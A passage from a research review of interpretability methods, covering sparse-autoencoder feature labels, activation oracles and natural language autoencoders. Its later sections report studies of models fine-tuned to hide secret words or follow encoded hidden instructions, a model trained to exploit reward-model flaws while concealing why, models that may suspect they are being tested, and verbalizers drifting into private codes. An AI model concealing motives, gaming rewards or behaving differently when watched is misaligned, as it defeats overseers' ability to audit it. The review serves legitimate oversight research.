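To address this, Jin and colleagues penalize features across a batch of texts as well as within each one. For each feature, they take the square root of the sum of its squared strengths over the batch, then add up the results. Suppose a batch has three texts with other S words and one with "short". With $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ as separate features, the penalty is $\sqrt{4} + \sqrt{1} = 3$. With absorption, it is $\sqrt{3} + \sqrt{2} \approx 3.15$, so the dictionary without the gap now has the lower penalty. If the batch had only one text of each kind, both penalties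 would be about 2.41, so the method works only when the general concept is more common than the specific one. A condition of this kind held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. They apply the penalty only to features with similar directions, since it would otherwise merge unrelated concepts, and they report less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction.

A feature that is active on a passage may also stop being active when the passage is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2 features in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. Features active on at least half of the sample nearly always stayed active on paraphrases. Features active on 0.5% to 5% of it survived 65% of the time in a small dictionary and 58.5% of the time in one that was four times as large and kept more features per token. When the group varied the two settings separately,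 raising the number of features kept per token from 32 to 128 lowered the average survival rate from 64.5% to 49.7%, while dictionary size hardly mattered.

Many of the rarer features sit close to the cutoff below which the SAE discards features, so a slight change in wording can push them under it. Some of them may legitimately depend on wording. But a feature labeled with a meaning, such as "requests for medical advice", should fire however someone phrases the request.

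### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

An SAE's weights start out as random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the starting weights. Each had 16,384 features, of which it kept the 64 strongest on each token. The group took one SAE and estimated how often each of its features reappeared in the others:

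$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of the other SAEs with a feature similar to } i}{95}$$

Two features counted as similar if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. The average feature reappeared about 75% of the time. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

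Stable features also had better labels. The group used SAEBench's detection test with a Qwen model as both explainer and scorer, and perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. A perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because each test had only 14 passages, two of them random. If the feature fired in the other 12, a scorer that accepted everything would be right 86% of the time. Stable and unstable features took the same test, though, so the gap is still informative. Stable features also fired more than twice as often, which might account for part of the gap.

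The labels also differed. Among those scoring above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to the letters "Tro" at the start of words, and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given 100 example labels marked as belonging to stable or unstable features, GPT-5 classified 100 others from their text alone with 88% accuracy.

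Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But the unstable features together covered nearly the same region of the activation space in every run, even though their individual directions changed, so they were not just noise.

The group reproduced this with artificial data. They created 100 features, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in one plane, and trained SAEs on mixtures of eight features at a time. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the other 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. This shows that such a plane is enough to cause instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model. Where a plane is the cause, a label describes one of several equally good ways of dividing the region.

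The dictionary's stability also depends on the SAE design. With the older kind of SAE, which penalizes feature strength instead of keeping a fixed number of features, only 0.3% of features were unstable and 81% were stable. But its reconstructions explained about 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main design. More training made the main design's features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

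On a GPT-2 with random weights, labels could still get high detection scores, in line with what Heap and colleagues found, but very few features were stable. Stability is therefore a useful second test of whether an SAE has found something the model learned. It does not show that a label is right, because a feature can return in every run with the same wrong label.

### One label for many features

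A label can be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier study. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features in 18 places across the two models. The annotators' notes show that these features were not interchangeable. Some fired mainly in algebra or scientific writing, some fired in several languages, and some helped predict "are" or "were".

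McCann measures how much a label reveals about which feature it came from. With $N$ features, and $n_a$ of them carrying label $a$, the information in bits is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

If three of four features are labeled "plural nouns" and the fourth is labeled "she", identifying a feature takes 2 bits, and its label provides on average $2 - \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 \approx 0.81$ of them. For the 722 features, a label provides on average 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed. A person who has read the label would on average still be choosing among the equivalent of about seven features.

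The 82.1% is probably too high an estimate of the problem for a typical dictionary. Nearly all of the most common labels concern grammatical number and gender, and McCann acknowledges that the annotators covered many features from the same conceptual area. Some features may also share a label because one concept passes through several layers, which would be a real property of the model.

McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, but has not tested this. Exact repetition may be rarer among them because explainers often write longer labels, such as those listing several example words in Gerasimov and colleagues' study. But two labels can be worded differently and still not distinguish their features.

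Ordinary detection would not reveal a collision, because "plural nouns" could predict the activations of all 101 features fairly well. McCann proposes comparing a feature with its neighbours, the features that fire on similar text. The scorer reads one passage that activates only the target feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and judges which fits the label better. If "plural nouns" describes both features equally well, the score will be about 0.5. McCann has not run the test, which would take about 32 times as many scorer calls as a single detection score.

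### Telling bad features from bad explanations

A feature may get a low score because it is incoherent or because the explainer missed a coherent pattern. A better explainer would help only in the second case. *DECODE* tries to distinguish the two cases for all 16,384 features of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B. Three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each wrote a label for every feature. The system scored each label on detection, fuzzing and how closely its meaning matched the activating passages. It also groups similar phrases from the three labels so that a person can see where the explainers agree. Agreement is imperfect evidence that a label is correct, because the three models could share a mistake.

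A person then sorts the features in three stages. They first look for pairs of features that divide a concept without any clear boundary, as with "sta" and "state". Next they check whether the labels fit the activating passages, and finally they look for the cause where a label does not fit. At each stage, a classifier learns from the person's decisions and extends them to the remaining features. Three experts each spent about two hours on this, with the following results.

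| Diagnosis | Source of the fault | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | None | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Noisy activation: no coherent pattern in the passages | Feature | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Incoherent splitting | Feature | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Missed syntax: the labels omit a pattern in spelling or form | Explainer | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context: the labels omit a shared topic or tone | Explainer | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

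All three experts attributed most failures to the features, and between 45% and 51% of the features were classed as well explained. These shares are rough, since each expert settled only 85 to 106 features by hand and the classifier decided the rest. To check the results, one researcher worked with Claude Opus 4.8 to label the 233 features that at least one expert had settled. Measured against these labels, the experts' decisions had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 across the five diagnoses, while the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. Difficult cases are overrepresented among the 233 features, so the classifier probably did better on the features nobody looked at.

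A baseline that used only the label scores and the similarity between features recognized 10% of noisy features and classed 58% of them as well-explained. The experts recognized 67% to 87% in their sessions. One expert ignored the label scores, another reported that they had little influence, and the third consulted them but never changed a decision because of them.

The third expert relied on the labels the explainers agreed on and read them before the passages. For one feature, the shared label was "missing". The expert searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. On a closer look, the passages contained paraphrases such as "citation omitted", and the expert reversed the decision. The same happened with two other features. The two experts who read the passages first had no such reversals, so the researchers recommend forming an interpretation before reading the labels.

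The large noisy category may contain several kinds of features. The researchers acknowledge that polysemantic features, and features best described by their effect on the output, might need their own categories. The passages also included many weak activations, which may have made some coherent features look noisy. Features for concepts that people lack would also end up in this category.

### Several labels for one unit

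An obvious response to polysemanticity is to give a unit more than one label. PRISM gives each unit five. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method that uses four language-model agents. The first proposes broad explanations of a neuron, the second breaks them into simple parts, the third groups the parts into distinct concepts, and the fourth revises the label for each concept, using the neuron's activations as feedback.

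PRISM's best label for a GPT-2 XL neuron had an average AUC of 0.85, against 0.64 for OpenAI's single label. The comparison favors PRISM because it sets the highest of five scores against one. With labels taken from other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's real labels. The improvement due to the labels is therefore closer to the gap between 0.65 and 0.85, which is still substantial. The average PRISM label scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's, so most of the five may not describe anything the neuron strongly responds to.

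The method gained little on SAE features. Its best label tied with a single label on GPT-2 small features and scored slightly lower on Gemma Scope features. If these features are less polysemantic, extra labels may add less. Neither score measures how well five labels together cover a unit, which would be the natural test of a multi-concept description. Even a complete set of labels would not identify which concept is present when the neuron fires.

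### Concepts without human words

All of these methods produce descriptions in ordinary language, and OpenAI warned in 2023 that a neuron might represent something people have no words for. *PRISM* reports that its own labels may also fail to capture complex structures such as graphs, or algorithms that are hard to put into words.

One proposal, called neologism learning, is to add words to the model's vocabulary. Hewitt describes this work, done with Robert Geirhos, Oyvind Tafjord and Been Kim, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. The researchers invent a word, written here as "~concept", and collect answers that share some property. They put the word into prompts such as "Give me a ~concept answer" and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input, until the model responds with answers of that kind. The rest of the model stays frozen, so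 everything the word means to the model has to be in its embedding.

They then ask the model what the new word means. To check its description, they substitute it for the invented word and see whether the answers have the same property. They call this plug-in evaluation. The test is behavioural, so a fluent description fails if it does not change the answers in the right way.

In an early experiment, the training answers for a new word were all single, very terse sentences. When asked for synonyms of the word, Google's Gemma-3-4B gave "lack", which the researchers took for a failure. But when they asked for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model gave little more than the main ingredients. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone, so "lack" was the better description in this respect. The effect partly carried over to the larger Gemini 2.5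 Pro. Hewitt calls such words machine-only synonyms.

Longer descriptions can be easier to understand. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), by the same four researchers, trained one word on incorrect answers, starting from the embedding of the ordinary word "single". The researchers asked the model open-ended questions about the word and had Gemini summarize the replies, because not every question got a useful reply for every word. One reply said the answers showed a "complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The new words also controlled the model better than examples in the prompt when the researchers wanted answers with several properties at once, such as being short and containing numbers.

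These experiments do not yet cover the concepts that worried OpenAI. The researchers had to choose properties that people already have words for, such as brevity and wrongness, because the model's account would otherwise be hard to judge. The new word also captures a pattern in a set of answers, whereas a label is supposed to describe a unit inside the model. To apply the method to an unfamiliar feature, someone would first have to collect text or behaviour that expresses it.

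The "lack" example also shows a weakness in using the plug-in test to check translations. "Lack" passes because it produces the right behaviour in the model, but a person reading it would not guess that it means a terse answer. "Single-sentence" is clear to a person but reproduces the behaviour less well. To convey the concept to people, a description would have to pass the plug-in test and also be clear to a reader. Hewitt adds that nobody has yet worked out when models can describe what they have learned in this way, and suspects that they may be less likely to do so for tasks that depend less on particular words.

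## Models trained to describe activations in free text

Since 2024, researchers have tried training language models to take an activation as input and describe it in ordinary sentences. The output, an activation description, concerns one activation at one token of one text, whereas a label is supposed to hold wherever its unit fires. This is a more direct way to learn what a model represents at one point in a text than piecing together the labels of the active features. Claude 3 Sonnet has a few hundred active features at a given point, and every wrong or overly broad label would carry over into the result.

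Models trained to describe activations in free text don't need an SAE's dictionary, but the usual test doesn't work on their descriptions. A description of a single activation makes no predictions about other texts, so developers have had to find other ways to tell good descriptions from bad ones.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed the idea in 2024 under the name LatentQA. They fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about activations, using synthetic conversations in which an instruction tells the assistant to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate. During training, the model receives activations from part of the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The researchers know the right answer because they know the instruction.

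Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models for the same task on more varied data. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the subject model. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the subject model's activation $\mathbf{v}$ to whatever the oracle has computed at the placeholder, $\mathbf{h}$:

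$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\| \, \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The fraction scales $\mathbf{v}$ to length 1, and the factor in front gives it the length of $\mathbf{h}$, so activations from any layer end up at a consistent size.

Besides Pan and colleagues' conversations, the oracles trained on seven yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and on a text prediction task. In the prediction task, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after it. Any text collection can supply examples for this task because no one has to write the answers. The whole training set had about a million examples, and training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end GPU.

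Three tests involved models with secrets. One used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although it hadn't been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. In another test, a Llama model followed hidden instructions given to it in encoded form, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Oracles did better than other interpretability methods on all three tasks, but on one of them, a method that didn't use the model's internals did better still. The strongest such method had the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is".

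Later tests were less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles for Qwen3 models often give answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently invent details when pressed for specifics. Many of their apparent successes have a simpler explanation, which the paper calls text inversion. Oracles are trained mostly to predict nearby tokens, so they can decode some of the nearby text from the activation and paraphrase it, which a person with the transcript could do without an oracle.

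Oracles do seem to detect some things that are not in the text. A forum version of the critique, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes steering a model very weakly towards a pirate persona. The oracle detected the change before it was visible in the output, while a language model reading the same output did not. The post also points out that fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may add a similar constant shift to its activations, which would make the secret-word test easier than reading an ordinary model. Karvonen and colleagues had tried to reduce this problem by using models whose fine-tuning data was 90% general chat.

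In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much such models recover from one activation. They took texts of at most 64 tokens, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers about Llama 3.1 8B's activations averaged 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.48 for a LatentQA model. Zhao and colleagues suggest using one model to reconstruct the source text from the activation and another to answer questions from the reconstruction alone, so that a person can inspect the text in between. After four rounds of training with rewards for preserving the gist, the details, and the names and numbers, this approach scored 0.61. The gain is somewhat uncertain, because the Qwen model that supplied the rewards also judged the final answers, and the share of highly repetitive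 reconstructions rose from under 1% to 28%.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes other changes as a partial remedy, including better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions at once, and a stronger injection. All of these question-answering models are limited by their training, which needs cases where somebody knows what an activation encodes.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

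*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is trained without known answers. It consists of two models, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. An SAE instead rebuilds the activation from feature strengths, which somebody still has to label.

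Sviatoslav Chalnev had independently arrived at nearly the same design and described it in March 2026 in the post *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. In Chalnev's early results, the descriptions were often plausible but lost a lot of information, and they were usually guesses about the surrounding text instead of good descriptions of the activation.

In Anthropic's version, the verbalizer is a full copy of the subject model. Its input is a fixed prompt to write four or five short snippets about an activation, with the activation replacing one of the prompt's tokens. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer the activation came from, with a learned linear map on top. It takes the snippets as input and outputs a vector the same length as the activation.

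A plain copy of the subject model can't serve as the verbalizer. It has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut passages of text at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. They then gave each passage to another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked it for the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 had no access to the activations, so the initial descriptions are its guesses, based on the text, at what the subject model might be representing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

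The two models then train together to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is a description of it written by the verbalizer $AV$, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's reconstruction of $h$ from $z$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the reconstruction error as its reward, because the error can't be differentiated through a choice of discrete words. For the open models, the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation, and training made those with lower error more likely. If four descriptions had errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, for instance, the first would become more likely and the last less likely.

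This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word choices drift from those it made after the warm start. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

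They report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, reinforcement learning raised the figure from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

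Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for private codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

### What researchers have found with NLAs

Anthropic's researchers first tried the method on a case they partly understood. Earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before starting the next line. When the researchers gave the same line to Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA's description at the line break also referred repeatedly to a rabbit.

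They then tested whether this description had anything to do with the output. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results, $\Delta$. They added this difference to the model's activation at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

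At a high enough strength $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had found the planning.

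A weakness of the rhyme experiment is that adding "mouse" to the description might simply make the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no numbers, so the effect can't come from promoting particular words. But the behaviour was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

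The most practical result came from investigating why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the user mentioned vodka, the only plausible cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual response language early and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. This led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated training prompts into English and left the responses in the original language. They found such examples when they searched the training data.

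An auditing benchmark tested NLAs more systematically. Researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They trained it on fabricated documents about a scientific paper listing 52 such flaws, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and then to exploit 47 of them while concealing the reason. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it found the motive linking its odd behaviours. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools.

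This is a clear improvement on a low base, but it depended on some favourable choices. The NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual flaws but never the idea that connected them, and auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read. NLAs also barely helped the agents find more of the odd behaviours. When the agents could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

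Anthropic has used NLAs in pre-release safety tests, mainly to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. A model that suspects this might behave better, and might not mention its suspicion. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. This flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour in coding, in which the model never voiced a suspicion, 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from its representation of being tested. The measure is not a probability, because the 50-token rule is arbitrary. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts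 than the measure flagged.

### How much of a description is unsupported

NLA descriptions contain a lot of confabulation, meaning specific claims that the evidence doesn't support. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and that false claims were usually related to the text in some way. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

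In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One judge model saw only the description and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic, its tense or whether it named a particular person. It also had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. Another judge saw both the description and the text up to the point of the activation, split the description into individual claims, and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

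| Subject model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

More than three-quarters of the claims lacked support in the text, yet a reader could answer about four out of five questions from the same descriptions. Both results can hold because a claim with a false detail can still tell a reader something true about the text. For example, one text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell", and the Qwen description says that somebody's "actual full name is Kristopher Ellis". The name is wrong, but a reader would learn that the text is about a person's real name, which is enough to answer many questions.

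Some of the unsupported claims may also be less serious than they seem, because the warm start teaches a verbalizer to write about what is likely to come next, and the preceding text cannot support a forecast. Lek and colleagues also used only one judge model for all these figures.

Lek and colleagues' more worrying finding came from training new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus-8B with Anthropic's recipe. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative but less reliable. Confabulation rose by up to 11 percentage points, whether measured by the number of unsupported claims or by the amount of text they occupied, and writing defects increased too. An index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects had correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 with the fraction of variance explained. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whatever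 the cause, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to bring more confabulation. The flat confabulation rate that Anthropic reported for its Claude models suggests that it may not have to, although the models and judges differed.

All of these figures come from comparing descriptions with the source text, so they don't measure whether a description is true of the subject model's computation. A description might quote the text correctly but mention nothing that the model used to choose its next word, or it might make a claim that the text doesn't support but that is accurate about the model. In the language-switching case, nothing in the English prompt established that the user was Russian, so a judge with only the text would have marked that claim as unsupported, even though it was the most useful part of the description.

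### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction is not a sign that the description was true. Suppose an NLA describes a state as one that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words lets the reconstructor roughly locate the activation. The part about softening bad news is a claim about what the state does. If that claim adds nothing to the reconstruction, the researchers could delete it, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would hardly change. If it does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score whenever it moves the result closer to the activation, whether or not it is true.

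Describing an activation in free text is different from testing the description by intervention. When somebody asks Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". Researchers replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong account of what the Texas feature does would have failed this test.

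One experiment in the original NLA study seems to count against the argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the input text, not the model's processing. Deleting a false claim also hurt reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text than when it was not, as expected if reconstruction depends on a claim's closeness to the text instead of its truth. The trend was also noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor a weak check on individual claims.

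Two tests support the argument, at least for one small model. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because the test detected topics known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing by that rate as a rough correction still gives fewer than one claim in ten that affected the reconstruction. Masking the content words ruined the reconstruction but paraphrasing them did not, so the score seems to depend on the gist.

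Dingeto also found that specific facts were much harder to recover from the activation than the gist, even with a simple classifier trained to do so. This may explain some of the confabulation. The verbalizer has learned to write four or five specific snippets, so when the activation doesn't contain the specifics, it has to make them up, and as a full language model it can make them plausible.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released NLA's reconstructor to choose between two descriptions for a given activation, picking the one whose reconstruction was closer to that activation. When the other description was of an activation from a different conversation, this method picked the right one in all 320 comparisons. When the other was the same description with one claim changed, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, which is barely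 distinguishable from guessing with 35 descriptions and a standard error of 6.7 points.

Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original description was true, since nobody can look up what an activation encodes. Lek and colleagues' figures cast doubt on this assumption. If most of the claims in a description were unsupported, many of the comparisons were between two false details, and there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to do better with the original. The result still shows that the score is a poor guide to individual claims, but it may understate how well the reconstructor would do with a true description.

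### Replies and proposed fixes

Anthropic's researchers do not claim that successful reconstruction proves a description true. They advise reading descriptions for themes and trusting a specific claim more when it appears at several neighbouring tokens. They found that claims that recurred across the last ten tokens of a text were more likely to be true, but this evidence again concerns claims about the text. Repetition is a weaker safeguard for claims about what the model is doing, because the same verbalizer writes every description and may have the same biases each time.

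They also corroborate their findings by independent methods, using training data to confirm the language-switching hypothesis and steering to confirm the planned rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this advice but think it works best where it is least needed, because researchers can check hypotheses about ordinary behaviour by other means. For a hidden goal or strategic deception that nobody planted in the model, there may be nothing to check against. Tests of whether a model suspects it is being evaluated fall in between. Steering and more realistic prompts show that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracked artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formats would respond in the same way.

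One could also ask the model directly whether it thinks it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model answering a follow-up question can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and might lie. The verbalizer receives a single activation and is rewarded for encoding it fully, so it may give an honest account even when the subject model would not. Šekrst and Geld object that a full encoding would identify the state completely without explaining what it does.

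They propose separating the two kinds of claim. A report would list claims that identify the activation separately from claims about its role, and would mark claims about its role as hypotheses until they passed an intervention test. The NLA makes such a test fairly easy. Researchers can edit the claim, see whether the reconstruction changes, and if it does, steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rhyme experiment. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is not evidence for the claim. Every report would also state how often the verbalizer's checkable claims turn out false, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest.

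Others have tried to change what training rewards. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual reward ignores some true information altogether. When activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that might have received that description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description reads "horizontal". This is true and rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the smallest possible error is 2, the same as with no description at all, and the verbalizer gets no credit.

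Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise with the help of the description. If the noisy copy is about midway between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" is enough to identify "right", so the verbalizer is rewarded for using it. Compared with their reruns of Anthropic's recipe, this change lowered the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus-8B. Readers could answer questions about the text about as accurately as before. This is progress, but most claims are still unsupported, and the new objective doesn't directly reward truth either. Denamganaï suggests adding a term that does so by training the pair to prefer a true description over a near-identical false one. Someone would have to know which description is true, which is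 fairly easy for claims about the text but much harder for claims about the model.

Dingeto's solution is to train the subject model instead of the verbalizer. During the subject model's training, small linear classifiers learn to read chosen facts from its activations, and the model adjusts so that those facts stay easy to read. In an artificial setting where Dingeto knew the content of every activation, ordinary NLAs developed private codes in all five runs, in which the reconstructor had learned to rely on false wording. With the new training, the codes disappeared and new verbalizers stated the chosen facts almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, a small real model, verbalizers stated them correctly only about 45% of the time, compared with almost never without this training. A simple classifier could read the facts reliably, though, and it still caught false claims when an adversary rewrote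 the description to keep the reconstruction score high.

That last result gives a monitor stronger evidence than the verbalizer's description alone. But the method only covers facts chosen in advance, and the developer has to build it in while training the model. It could keep a model's record of a diamond's location readable if people knew to ask for it, but it can't help with a concept nobody has thought of yet.

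## Whether stronger explainers write better labels

OpenAI tied its neuron labels to its plan for automated alignment research, arguing that the method would improve along with the models carrying it out. Its 2023 results supported this only in part. Average scores rose as the explainer became more capable, but GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did, and the technique worked poorly on larger subject models. Atkinson and Feucht, summarizing the same experiments, say that scores improved only slowly with a larger explainer and fell sharply as the subject model grew.

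At face value, those trends count against the plan, because explainer and subject models will grow together. Since then, researchers have moved from neurons to SAE features, trained models specifically to write labels, and let explainers run their own tests.

### People and models labelling the same features

Paulo and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Three models of different strength labelled SAE features of Gemma 2 9B, and people labelled 100 of the same features. The table gives the labels' median scores on two tests. Its first row shows the 2023 average for one layer of GPT-2 XL, which isn't directly comparable because it covers neurons rather than SAE features.

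| Explainer | Subject and units | Test | Explainer's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL, neurons in layer 10 | Simulation | 0.147 | Higher than GPT-4's |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B, SAE features | Fuzzing | 0.70 | 0.75 |
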